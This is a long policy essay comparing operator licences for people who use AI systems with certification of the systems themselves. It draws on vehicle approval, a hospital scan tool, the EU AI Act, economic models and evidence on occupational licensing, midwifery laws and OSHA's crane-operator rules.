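# Licensing the people who operate AI systems, compared with certifying the systems

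## Regulating the person or regulating the system

Governments that want people to use a dangerous machine safely can regulate the person who operates it, the machine itself, or both. For driving they do both, with an examiner testing the driver and a separate authority setting the rules for the car. Regulators of artificial intelligence now face the same choice, since they can test the doctors, drivers and officials who work with AI systems, the systems themselves, or both.

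In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, and manufacturers must certify that their cars comply before selling them. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a guide for state lawmakers, recommends keeping roughly this division between federal and state government for self-driving cars. In Britain, manufacturers need approval from an independent body. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* explains that this body tests sample vehicles and must be satisfied that the factory will keep producing cars that match them. The approval covers a type of vehicle rather than each individual car, according to the British government's guidance page *Vehicle approval*.

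The process for drivers is quite different. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists a written exam, a practical exam, an initial permit, and a licence that the authorities can take away for bad driving or declining fitness. Pilots and nuclear plant operators also need a minimum education and a minimum number of supervised hours.

A driving examiner tests whether a learner can handle a car in traffic, but not whether the car she later buys has working brakes. The engineers who approve that car do not know who will drive it. A drunk driver in an approved car and a careful driver in a car with faulty steering are both dangerous, but the causes are unrelated and so are the remedies.

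The division between regulating the person and regulating the system is harder to keep once software does the driving, as in London. On 3 September 2026 Uber and the British self-driving company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there, with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, attributes the driver's presence to the legal route the companies chose. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a human has to sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and carry legal responsibility for the journey. A permit scheme that allows driverless trials had opened in May, but by early September no company had finished its first stage in London.

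The choice between regulating the person and regulating the system also changes which authority decides. Transport for London licenses taxis and private hire services, but the national government issues the driverless permits, and the city authority can only give or refuse consent. London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues for moving that power back to the city.

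Lohn considers giving the software a driving test and finds the idea promising but not yet practical, since the tests for operators were designed for humans. Failures also spread differently among human drivers than among cars that run the same software. Human drivers vary, so they are unlikely all to make the same mistake at the same moment, but it isn't feasible to examine each of them in depth. Engineers can examine one piece of software thoroughly, but any fault they miss will be in every car that runs it.

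### Licences, credentials, registration and certificates

An operator licence is legal permission for a named person to do a task, given after proof of competence and open to withdrawal. Its essential feature is that practising without one is unlawful, as in Vermont's law (Justia, *2020 Vermont Statutes*, 2020). A credential is any proof of a person's competence, whether or not the law requires it, so licences are only one kind of credential. Someone with a voluntary certificate may use a title that others may not, but others remain free to do the same work. Registration requires only that the worker give the state a name, an address and a description of the services on offer, without any proof of competence.

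System certification is a finding, made before or during use, that a machine or AI system meets set requirements. A regulator can certify a product in general or for one particular use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes the narrower approach, with an assessor scoring each deployment of an AI system on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability before authorising it.

| | What it attaches to | What the holder or maker must show | Is it lawful to go without? |
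|---|---|---|---|
| Operator licence | A named person | Competence, usually through exams, training or experience | No |
| Voluntary certification | A named person | Competence, to the standard of the issuing body | Yes, but without the title |
| Registration | A named person | Name, address and services | No |
| System certification | A machine or AI system | That it meets set requirements | Depends on the law for that product |

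Everyday usage is less consistent than the table. The international standards definition quoted in IAF's *What is certification* (2021) applies "certification" to "products, processes, systems or persons", provided a third party does the attesting. American carmakers vouch for their own cars, which US law calls certification but this definition does not. Occupational titles can mislead too, so the useful test is whether a person without the document may lawfully do the job. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the "certified nurse aide" in American nursing homes, who needs the certificate before doing the work and therefore effectively holds a licence.

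The National Governors Association quotes four conditions from Nebraska's code for licensing an occupation. The work must be able to do the public real harm, and practitioners must work too independently to be closely supervised. Lawmakers must be able to define the scope of practice (the tasks the licence allows) clearly enough to distinguish it from that of other professions. The tasks must not be mostly things the general public does anyway. Interpreting brain scans seems to meet all four conditions. Asking a chatbot to tidy up a letter fails at least the last, and much office use of AI looks more like this than like interpreting scans.

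### The people around one hospital tool

An AI system usually involves several people and organisations, and a rule aimed at one of them may not apply to the others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency clinicians look at the flags, interpret the images themselves and decide what to do for the patient.

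The provider is the company that developed the tool or put it on the market. The deployer is the hospital. The operators are the people who use, deploy or supervise the tool at work, including the emergency clinician who reads its flags. An overseer is someone assigned to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. In this hospital, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for "drift", a gradual loss of performance.

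Gaube and colleagues also distinguish immediate oversight, in which someone corrects one patient's report on the spot, from slower oversight, in which someone studies results across many patients and then retrains the tool. They add a compliance officer, who enforces regulations and contracts. A clinician who overrides a wrong score is therefore doing some oversight, whatever her job title, so the line between user and overseer is not sharp.

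The European Union's AI Act uses "operator" in another sense. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and providers' authorised representatives as operators. The hospital and the software company are therefore both operators under the Act, but the radiologist is not when she is working as the hospital's employee.

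### Three meanings of "AI licensing"

People who call for "AI licensing" may have any of three schemes in mind, and they can easily talk past each other.

One approach would license the companies that build AI models, requiring them to get the government's permission before training or releasing a model. American lawmakers have come close to this in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. If companies could release a model until an official objected, that power would be a veto rather than a licence. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports,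 with duties that vary by the size of the developer. A duty to report is not a licence either, though all of these measures regulate the company.

Licensing the individuals who build models would be more like licensing structural engineers. A named person would have to qualify before doing certain work, regardless of employer. This would be a big change for American software. In 2025 only 6.4% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations held a licence of any kind, compared with 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technicians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Another 6.9% of computer and mathematical workers had a certificate but no licence. They are the only occupational group in the table with more people who hold just a certificate than people who hold a licence.

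An operator licence, in the strict sense, is a licence for the people who use or supervise AI systems at work. The drivers in Wayve's London cars hold one of a sort, but it is a private hire driver's licence, a kind that predates the software they now supervise. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes this weakness in the professions generally. A licence attests to the holder's own judgment, and it is no longer clear what it attests to when a model drafted the diagnosis or the contract review. The paper argues that current AI legislation regulates the systems and does not address that problem. This is mostly right, but the EU Act's *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, although it does not require them to hold a licence.

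This section sets aside two other uses of the word "licence". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses licences for AI chips, which are cryptographic keys that unlock a chip for a fixed amount of computation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for a licensed "operator" to oversee any self-driving vehicle that travels without a responsible person inside. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare this role to that of a bus operator. The licence goes to a company rather than to a person who has passed a test, and the company must know where its vehicles are and keep them maintained and insured.

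### Automation bias

Any plan to make AI safe by putting a competent person in charge of it must deal with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 14 of the EU Act, as set out by the European Commission, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A clinician who sees a low haemorrhage score might only glance at a scan she would otherwise have studied, or she might accept a false alarm and send a healthy patient for treatment. She could make either mistake despite knowing how to spot a bleed, because she may not look for one. Better tools may make the habit worse, since checking feels more pointless when a tool is wrong on one scan in a thousand than when it is wrong on one in a hundred. A British advertising rule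 addresses the same worry. The Automated Vehicles Act, as the Department for Transport explains, makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance feature in ways that could lead the public to think it can drive the car, because a driver who believes this may stop watching the road.

### Seven ways things go wrong

Automation bias is only one cause of accidents. The seven types of failure below cover most of what a regulator would want to prevent, each with an invented example involving the head-scan tool.

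1. A system fault under correct use: the hospital follows the instructions, and the tool sends a patient with a bleed to the back of the queue before any doctor has seen the scan.
2. An operator's error with a sound system: the tool flags a bleed correctly, and the clinician opens the wrong patient's file.
3. A system fault that the operator fails to catch: the tool gives a low score to a scan with a visible bleed, and the radiologist signs it off as clear.
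4. Deliberate misuse: an employee runs a celebrity's scan through the tool and sells the result to a newspaper.
5. Use in a setting the system was not built for: the provider designed the tool for adults, and the hospital uses it on infants.
6. A change to the system after approval: the provider sends out an update that makes the tool worse at finding small bleeds.
7. Pressure or understaffing by the employer: the hospital gives one radiologist so many scans that she has a few seconds for each.

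Faults are fairly common even when operators use a system correctly. Lohn pointed out in 2020 that the best image classifiers still failed more than once in a hundred uses, even on pictures like those in their training data. The least demanding level in aviation standards tolerates about one failure in a thousand hours. A system that processed ten images a second would process 36 million in that time, so it would need an accuracy of about 0.99999997 to meet the standard. Lohn adds that engineers can build a reliable whole out of less reliable parts, for instance by giving a human the chance to intervene. This is a large part of why hospitals and carmakers want a person present, but it also means that a fault in the system can be treated as the operator's failure to catch it.

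The borders between the other types are not always clear. In the EU Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means any use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. This can include the well-meaning doctor who tries the adult tool on an infant, who does not belong in the same category as the employee selling scans. Systems also do not always fail suddenly on unfamiliar inputs. Lohn found that performance declined gradually as the images became less like the training data. This is good news in one way, but it also means there may be no clear sign when the tool stops being good enough.

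The Act counts a change after approval as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Drift can fall outside this definition. If the hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat a different mix of patients, the tool may get worse even though nobody has changed its code. This is closer to use in the wrong setting, except that the setting changed after the tool was introduced.

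Employer pressure is the hardest of the seven to see from outside because it usually looks like somebody else's mistake. Gaube and colleagues count the time available for review among the conditions of effective oversight, and they warn about making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. When the overloaded radiologist misses a bleed, the incident report will probably name her and may not mention whoever drew up the rota.

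## How an operator licence works and what licensing does to quality and price

An operator licence has six parts: entry requirements, an examination, a scope of practice, renewal, a procedure for complaints and discipline, and a penalty for working without a licence. A licence can be strict in one part and require almost nothing in another, so the rules for two licensed occupations may have little in common. Early American laws on midwives illustrate this well, because states were regulating the work for the first time and made very different choices. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, collected the laws that states and cities passed up to 1940.

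### The parts of a licence

Entry requirements determine who may apply. Mississippi judged aspiring midwives on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California, Washington and Wisconsin required them to graduate from a recognised school of midwifery and pass a state examination. Requirements vary just as widely today. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) reports that an American can qualify to drive a tractor-trailer by passing a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, while an electrician needs several years of classes and apprenticeship.

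These requirements keep out people who are too young or too ill for the work, and people who would not train unless they had to. They work badly when the amount of training required has little to do with the danger of the work. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, points out that Michigan requires 45 days of training and two exams for ambulance technicians, but 420 days of training for barbers. Some entry rules have nothing to do with competence. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an early study, gives the example of cities that cap the number of taxis. Once a city has issued all its permits, new drivers cannot get one, however skilled they are.

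An examination identifies people who sat through the training without learning much. Written exams are cheap to run, but they mostly test recall, and a trainee midwife can memorise the signs of a difficult labour and still fail to recognise one in practice. A practical test is closer to the job, but it is short, the candidate knows that somebody is watching, and the emergencies that make skill valuable rarely occur during it. From 1907, New York City required midwives to attend at least 20 deliveries under a physician's supervision. Supervised work gives the authorities more evidence of skill than an exam does, as long as the supervisor is honest and pays attention.

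A licence's scope of practice stops its holder from taking on work beyond their competence. Seven states banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and New Jersey and Washington made them send for a physician if labour became abnormal. A scope can be too broad, as when a general certificate covers cranes that its holder has never operated. It can also be too narrow. Anderson and colleagues cite research on nurse practitioners, who do some of the work of doctors. It found that in states that barred them from prescribing controlled drugs, infant mortality was no lower and routine check-ups for children cost more.

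Renewal is supposed to remove operators whose skill, health or knowledge has declined since they qualified. A lifetime licence shows only that its holder was competent when they qualified, perhaps thirty years ago on a machine that is no longer made. Renewal that requires just a fee and a form has the same weakness, and compulsory courses are slightly better, but they prove only attendance. A similar gap arises when a state first licenses an occupation and lets existing workers continue without meeting the new standard, which is known as "grandfathering". This avoids a sudden shortage of workers, but it exempts the people whose habits the law was meant to change. Some midwifery laws, for example, exempted women who had already practised for a set number of years.

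Licensing boards depend on complaints to identify operators who qualify easily and then behave badly. A board can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence for misconduct or incompetence, according to the legal reference site FindLaw, but it first has to hear about the bad work. The operator's colleagues are best placed to recognise it. However, according to Econlib, an economics site with a free-market outlook, professionals are reluctant to report one another, and boards are usually keener to prosecute unlicensed outsiders than to discipline their own licensees. Customers complain too, but they can't easily judge the work, which is one reason for requiring a licence.

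Without a penalty for unlicensed work, the other five parts would amount to a voluntary certificate. Illinois began licensing medical practice in 1877, and a year later its Board of Health estimated that the law had driven at least 1,400 unqualified practitioners out of the state. Compliance could be much weaker elsewhere. A 1912 survey of 119 midwives in one Maryland county found that only 21 had a licence. Missouri deliberately exempted women who did not practise midwifery as a profession or charge for it, so a neighbour who helped at births for free needed no licence, even though she could carry the same infections.

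### The economic case for a minimum standard

Employers already have a reason to look for good operators. The usual argument for also having a government standard starts from Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of those on sale and therefore the price. In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars sell, even though some buyers value every car more than its owner does.

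Hayne Leland applied this argument to licensing in his 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*. In a simplified version, operators take the place of cars. Suppose operators' quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an operator of quality q can earn q in another job. Buyers value the operator's work at 1.5q, so every hire would be worth making. But buyers cannot see q, so they will pay only 1.5 times the average quality of the operators on offer.

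If every operator takes part, the average quality is 0.5 and buyers pay 0.75. Operators whose quality is above 0.75 can earn more elsewhere, so they leave. The average quality among the rest is 0.375, so buyers pay about 0.56. More operators leave, and the price falls by a quarter in every round until the market is empty. In general, the operators willing to work at a price p have qualities from 0 to p. Their average quality is p/2, so buyers will pay 0.75p, which is less than p.

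Now suppose the regulator bans operators below a minimum quality L. Those willing to work at price p have qualities between L and p, averaging (L + p)/2, so buyers will pay 0.75(L + p). The price settles where this equals p, which gives p = 3L. If L = 1/3, the price is 1, which is just enough to attract the best operator, so everyone above the standard works. Raising the standard further can't attract better operators, because the best are already working. At L = 1/2, it excludes half of all operators, including those between 1/3 and 1/2, whose work was worth more to buyers than anything they could do elsewhere.

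| Minimum standard L | Price | Operators at work | Total gain from hiring, compared with a market where buyers can see quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | None | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Those from 0.2 to 0.6 | 32% |
| 1/3 | 1 | The best two thirds | 89% |
| 1/2 | 1.125 | The best half | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1.35 | The best fifth | 36% |

On average, buyers in this example pay exactly what the work is worth to them, so the standard neither helps nor hurts them. In Leland's own model, the price also depends on how many operators are available, so a strict standard can hurt buyers by making operators scarce. The blog Healthcare Economist works through the equations. A standard does the most good when buyers care a lot about quality and keep buying as the price rises, and when good quality is cheap to provide. Leland also accepted that certification would probably be better still, since it can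 show buyers which operators are good without banning anyone.

The argument depends on good operators having better options elsewhere. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger considered the opposite case, in which the best operators have the worst alternatives. This might be true of people whose skill is useless on any other machine. A fall in pay then drives out the worst operators first, and a minimum standard might not help. Metzger concluded that hidden quality does not by itself justify a licence.

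The Stanford economist Jonathan Berk has a broader objection, summarised by the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2018). He argues that buyers already pay less in a market that contains charlatans, which compensates them for the risk, and that forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices. This is a good answer to the view that the existence of bad operators is enough to justify licensing. It is less convincing when buyers underestimate the danger, because then the price does not fall far enough.

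Leland's model takes each operator's quality as fixed. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats it as partly the result of training. If customers cannot tell how much training a professional has had, or how carefully she works, she earns little extra for either. A licence requires every entrant to train, and trained people find careful work easier, so they are less tempted to cut corners. Customers pay for the training through higher prices. Shapiro finds that licensing tends to benefit customers who value quality highly, such as a rich household that gets a better electrician, at the expense of those who do not, such as a poor household that may end up doing its own wiring.

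### When the harm falls on other people

A separate argument for licensing applies when someone other than the buyer gets hurt, and it holds even if quality is visible. If a builder can see that an operator has quality 0.1 in the example above, the builder will hire him at some price between 0.1 and 0.15, and both will gain. If the operator also imposes an expected loss of 0.2 on people walking past the site, the hire does more harm than good, but neither party has a reason to call it off. A voluntary certificate would not help, because the builder already has the information it would provide. Berk's point about prices does not help either, since a lower price does not compensate passers-by.

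A ban on operators below a certain standard would prevent this hire. Making the builder pay for injuries might also prevent it, at a lower cost. Kleiner and Soltas note that truckers already face insurance and bonding requirements meant to make them bear the cost of harm to others. Making firms pay works less well when the harm is too large for the firm to cover or too hard to trace to the operator.

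### What researchers have measured

Researchers broadly agree that licensing raises prices. Kleiner and Soltas used US survey data from 2015 to 2018, covering about 625,000 workers in 483 occupations. States license different occupations (Minnesota licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin does not), so Kleiner and Soltas calculated the share of workers with a licence for each occupation in each state. They compared pay and employment with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. They found that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. The wage figure held up well under different methods, but the employment figure shrank to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant when they compared only similar occupations within a state.

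Kleiner and Soltas estimated from these figures that licensing destroys about 12% of the total value that workers and customers get from an occupation. They reasoned that more people would join an occupation if licensing made it more attractive on balance, and that customers would spend more on it in total if licensing improved the service by more than it raised the price. Employment fell, however, and total spending seems to have fallen too. Workers bear about 70% of the loss, because higher pay makes up for only about 60% of the cost of the training. Customers bear the rest, though the estimate of their loss is too imprecise to rule out zero. The 12% also depends on assumptions about how readily workers change occupations and customers switch to other services, and it varies from about 8% to 22% across the range of assumptions they tried.

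The price effect also appears in individual jobs. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied over a million household requests for home improvement quotes on an American platform. They scored the strictness of each state's rules for each trade, using requirements such as fees, exams and training. Rules one standard deviation stricter were associated with 2.2% fewer quotes and 3.2% higher sale prices. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, the price increase was about 21%. A standard deviation is a large difference here, equal to the gap between the average rules and those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who need five years of experience, two exams and $737 in fees.

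Customers did not seem to benefit from the higher prices. Under stricter rules they were no more likely to give five stars or to use the platform again. They also gave little weight to licences when choosing whom to hire. The platform typically took about six days to verify a licence before displaying a badge, so Farronato and colleagues could compare a professional's chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared. They found no significant change, whereas a professional's first review produced an immediate jump. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of people who had bought home services put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. The published version of the study, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), adds some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

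Star ratings are a poor guide to some kinds of quality, as Farronato and colleagues acknowledge. A customer notices that the roofer was late, but may not learn for years that he ignored basic safety measures. Their data could also miss rare disasters and harm to neighbours. Kleiner and Soltas face a similar problem because they infer quality from what customers will pay. They calculate that the benefit to third parties would reverse their conclusion only if it were worth about 8.6% for each year of required training, roughly as much as customers themselves will pay for the training. They think a benefit that large is implausible for occupations that only some states license, but admit there is little evidence either way.

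The best evidence on safety comes from the licensing of midwives. In data from 1900 to 1940, about 650 American women died for every 100,000 live births. At the start of the period, most women gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife in charge, so a death was easier to connect to one person's work than in a modern hospital. States introduced licensing in different years, and Anderson and colleagues had death counts from before and after the change for 18 states. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War, so the fall among their own patients would have been about 18%, assuming that licensing did not change their share of births.

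The states that licensed midwives might also have been improving hygiene in other ways at the same time. To check this, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. Licensing had no detectable effect on either. They also found no sign that maternal deaths had begun to fall before the laws took effect. The effect on maternal deaths was strongest in towns and cities, where by many accounts the authorities enforced the laws more strictly. In rural areas it was too small to distinguish from zero.

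The contents of the laws seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Even laws that required only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer were associated with a fall of about 5%. Requiring an exam made almost no difference to this estimate. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school seemed to increase the effect, but the figures are too imprecise to show that any kind of law worked better than another.

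### Why the results differ

The midwifery laws introduced licensing where there had been none, whereas Farronato and colleagues compared stricter rules with looser ones. In the worked example, going from no standard to L = 1/3 recovers nearly all the value lost to hidden quality, and going on to L = 1/2 loses some of it again. Kleiner and Kudrle's comparison of US Air Force recruits, as described by Anderson and colleagues, fits this pattern. Recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others, and there was evidence that strict rules raised the price of basic dental care.

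The required skills also differ in cost. A South Carolina health official described the instruction for midwives as mainly "what not to do", plus simple rules of cleanliness. This was cheap to teach, and childbed fever, the infection it was meant to prevent, caused 38% of the maternal deaths in the data. Leland's model supports a standard when good quality costs little, as it did here. The number of professional midwives did not fall measurably, although the census mostly missed the untrained women who helped at births. Requiring five years of experience for a plumber is far more expensive, and it is less clear what danger the fifth year removes. Anyone proposing licences for AI users would be starting from nothing, as the midwifery reformers were, but would still need to find a practice like handwashing that is cheap to teach and prevents serious harm.

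Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that some states license and others do not, so their main result is weak evidence about surgeons, whom every state licenses. By extending the trend in their data, they estimate that licensing raises what customers will pay by about 50% in occupations that every state licenses, but not at all in those that no state licenses. These estimates are at the edge of the data, so they deserve some caution. If the 50% figure is roughly right, though, licensing is worthwhile where it is universal, and lawmakers have been better at choosing what to license than the 12% loss suggests.

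### The objection that licences protect incumbents

Critics of licensing often say that it mainly serves the people who already have licences. The worked example shows why licence holders might want a strict standard. An operator of quality 0.9 earns 1 when L = 1/3, 1.125 when L = 1/2, and 1.35 when L = 0.8. At L = 0.8 the law shuts out four operators in five and most of the market's value is lost, but she earns more than at either lower standard. Leland concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

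Grandfathering strengthens the objection, because incumbents collect the higher price without paying for the training. Kleiner and Soltas suggest this is one reason existing workers often support licensing even though it leaves workers worse off on average. The costs fall unevenly on the people who come later. Licensing cut employment by about half among the demographic groups that change occupation most often, and hardly at all among the more settled half of workers. Someone who expects to stay in a trade for three years, rather than thirty, probably can't recover the cost of a licence.

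The history of midwifery only partly supports the objection. Doctors campaigned hard against midwives, who were their competitors, and some wanted to abolish the occupation. Studies at the time found higher death rates among women attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives, partly because doctors carried infections from other patients, though doctors may also have handled harder births. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political power to resist. The campaign was highly self-interested, yet the laws that came out of it appear to have saved lives. A suspicious motive is a good reason to measure a licence's effects, but we can't infer those effects from the motive, because an interested party can be right about a risk.

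Defenders of licensing can also accept much of the objection and change the rules. A government could stop letting the profession set the standard, give incumbents a few years to pass the same test as newcomers, and recognise licences from other states, which FindLaw calls reciprocity. If only the buyer is at risk, it could replace the licence with a voluntary certificate and let uncertified workers compete. Incumbents would resist most of these changes. They also tend to know best what a competent operator must be able to do, so a regulator who excludes them completely may write a bad test.

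## Crane operators and the limits of a general certificate

Until 2010, American construction firms decided for themselves who was fit to operate a crane. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, told them to use only people "qualified by training or experience", but did not require a test. Its crane standard had hardly changed since 1971, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Safety in the Construction Industry*. OSHA then tried to rely on certificates, found that almost nobody in the industry trusted a certificate by itself, and eventually required both a certificate and a check by the employer.

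### From employers' judgment to certificates

In 2003 OSHA set up a committee of crane users, manufacturers, unions, insurers and others to negotiate a new standard. OSHA's final rule, *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018), explains that the committee considered the general duty on employers ineffective and thought crane work would not become much safer without written and practical tests verified by an independent body. The advice was not entirely disinterested, because the committee included an organisation that trained and tested operators, but it also included employers who would have to pay for the tests.

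The 2010 rule gave operators of most construction cranes until November 2014 to get a certificate, either from an accredited testing organisation or from an employer's programme approved by an outside auditor. A state or local licence could also count, and the armed forces could approve their own operators. Working without any of these would be unlawful, so the certificate was in effect an operator licence, even when a private body issued it. A testing organisation's certificate was valid with any employer, but it had to name a type of crane and a lifting capacity.

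After OSHA published the rule, many people in the industry noticed that the employer's duty to check competence would end the day certificates became compulsory. A firm could then have put a certified operator on a large crane with unfamiliar attachments without checking whether he could handle it. OSHA postponed the deadline to 2017, and then to November 2018, while it worked on a replacement.

Every employer that OSHA consulted wanted to keep a role in checking operators, and the company representatives all said they would not let someone run a crane on a certificate alone. Some compared the certificate to a learner's permit. The operators' union explained that in the practical exam a candidate hoists and lowers a load and guides it through a course. The exam does not cover working near power lines, lifting a load the operator cannot see, sharing a lift with another crane or judging the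 wind. One of the union's branches added that nobody could afford to simulate every such situation at a training site. A contributor to the trade newspaper DJC wrote that too many courses last one to three days and teach just enough to pass the written exam.

OSHA's main example was a crane collapse that killed four people and involved the company Deep South Crane & Rigging. The operator had a certificate for that type of crane, but the controls on this one differed significantly from those he knew. The accident happened before the 2010 rule, when the employer had a general duty to use qualified people, but neither that vague duty nor the certificate prevented it.

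In a study of crane accidents from 1983 to 2013, HAAG Engineering, a firm that investigates accidents, recommended that employers check operators on the particular crane model, in addition to the general certificate. HAAG also considered having the certificate name the exact model, but estimated that developing tests for the existing models alone would take decades, and each new model would have to stand idle until someone had written a test for it.

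### Training, certification and evaluation

OSHA adopted much the same solution in November 2018. Employers must now train operators, make sure they are certified or licensed, and evaluate each one on the equipment and tasks they will be assigned.

Training must combine formal and practical instruction. A trainer must watch the learner continuously, apart from breaks of up to 15 minutes, and an uncertified learner may not lift people or work near power lines. Training continues after certification if the operator moves to new equipment or a new kind of task.

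The certificate covers general knowledge and basic skill, including how to read a load chart, which gives the weight a crane can lift in each position. It lasts five years, after which operators must retest. OSHA considered abolishing the retest, and some employers argued that five years of safe work should be enough. OSHA kept it, partly because an operator can go years without an accident and still fall behind on changes in technology or have a series of near misses. California's rules for general industry are more lenient and let operators skip the practical retest if they document 1,000 hours on the relevant type of crane, according to *Petition 598* (2023), in which the National Commission for the Certification of Crane Operators (NCCCO) asked for stricter rules.

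In the evaluation, the operator has to show that he can use the crane's safety devices, software and attachments, and do the lifts the job requires. OSHA first proposed to assess "judgment" as well. Contractors objected that judgment is almost impossible to observe in an evaluation, and that after an accident anybody could blame the operator's judgment. OSHA replaced "judgment" with the "ability to recognize and avert risk", such as noticing that the ground will not support the crane and asking for a different one.

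The evaluator must sign a dated record that names the evaluator and the operator and identifies the crane by make, model and configuration. The employer must keep this record available at the worksite for as long as it employs the operator. A supervisor can then compare the crane in use with the one in the record, which a certificate for a general type of crane would not allow. Employers could rely on earlier assessments of operators they already employed, but they still had to write them down.

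The evaluator needs relevant knowledge and experience but does not need a certificate, and may be the person who trained the operator. NCCCO objected that trainers are poor judges of their own trainees. OSHA replied that the certificate already provides an independent check, and that a trainer can observe the operator doing real work over many days. This division is reasonable, but it lets the employer decide whether someone can operate a particular crane when it may urgently need an operator.

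OSHA also stopped requiring certificates to specify lifting capacity. A crane's capacity depends on its boom length, boom angle and counterweights, so the figure on a certificate is a poor measure of how difficult a lift is. One employer complained that an operator certified for cranes of up to 21 tons had to take a different exam to use a 23-ton crane. Another commenter estimated that about 83% of certified operators would have failed to meet the capacity requirement, and nobody gave OSHA evidence that the requirement made cranes safer. Testing organisations may still certify by capacity.

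OSHA estimated that dropping the requirement saved the industry about $25.7 million in one-off costs. The extra evaluations, paperwork and training cost about $1.6 million a year for some 117,000 operators, or roughly $14 each. That figure is low partly because OSHA assumed that half of employers were already doing the evaluations.

### Whether certificates made cranes safer

Some employers and trade groups asked OSHA to abolish certification. One argued that OSHA would not be adding an evaluation if it believed certificates verified basic skills. OSHA answered that the certificate tests general competence and the evaluation tests competence on a particular machine. It also said it had already tried relying on employers alone, which had not appeared to reduce deaths and injuries from operator error.

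The critics were right that a certificate is not enough, but it can still be useful, because an outside examiner can fail someone whom a busy employer would pass. NCCCO told OSHA that its examiners had stopped at least 685 practical exams since 2010 because of unsafe acts, and that at least 3,755 certified operators had failed their recertification exams.

OSHA's claim about the old employer duty is harder to accept. The National Safety Council's *Certification in Crane Operations*, produced with NCCCO's charitable foundation, found that crane deaths in construction were already falling by about 4% a year before the 2010 rule. Voluntary certification was spreading in those years, so it may explain some of the decline. But the United States never tried a detailed, documented employer duty without compulsory certificates, so nobody knows whether that would have worked as well.

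The figures that supporters cite most often come from California, which made certification compulsory for operators of mobile and tower cranes in June 2005. State officials compared accidents in the three years before and after. NCCCO's *California crane fatalities drop after certification introduced* (2008) gives the results:

| Type of accident | Deaths, 2002–05 | Deaths, 2005–08 | Injury cases, 2002–05 | Injury cases, 2005–08 |
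|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with high-voltage lines | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Struck by a load | 4 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Mobile crane overturned | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 30 | 13 |

Luck probably does not explain the whole drop. If each of the 12 deaths had been equally likely to fall in either period, the chance of two or fewer in the second would be about 2%. A national decline of 4% a year would also account for only about one of the eight fewer deaths. But the comparison includes no other state and does not adjust for the amount of crane work in California. The pattern is also odd, because overturned cranes were the only category that did not improve, and knowledge of load charts should prevent overturning.

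Ontario's figures cover a much longer period, from 1969 to 2002. A study cited by the National Safety Council found that deaths fell by nearly 81% after the province introduced compulsory training and licensing. Ontario standardised these requirements from 1979 and applied them to all new operators by 1982. Because it introduced training and licensing together, the result cannot show what a test would achieve alone. The fall also reflects other improvements in the industry over those years. Even without any new law, a decline of 4% a year would halve deaths in 17 years and cut them by three quarters in 34.

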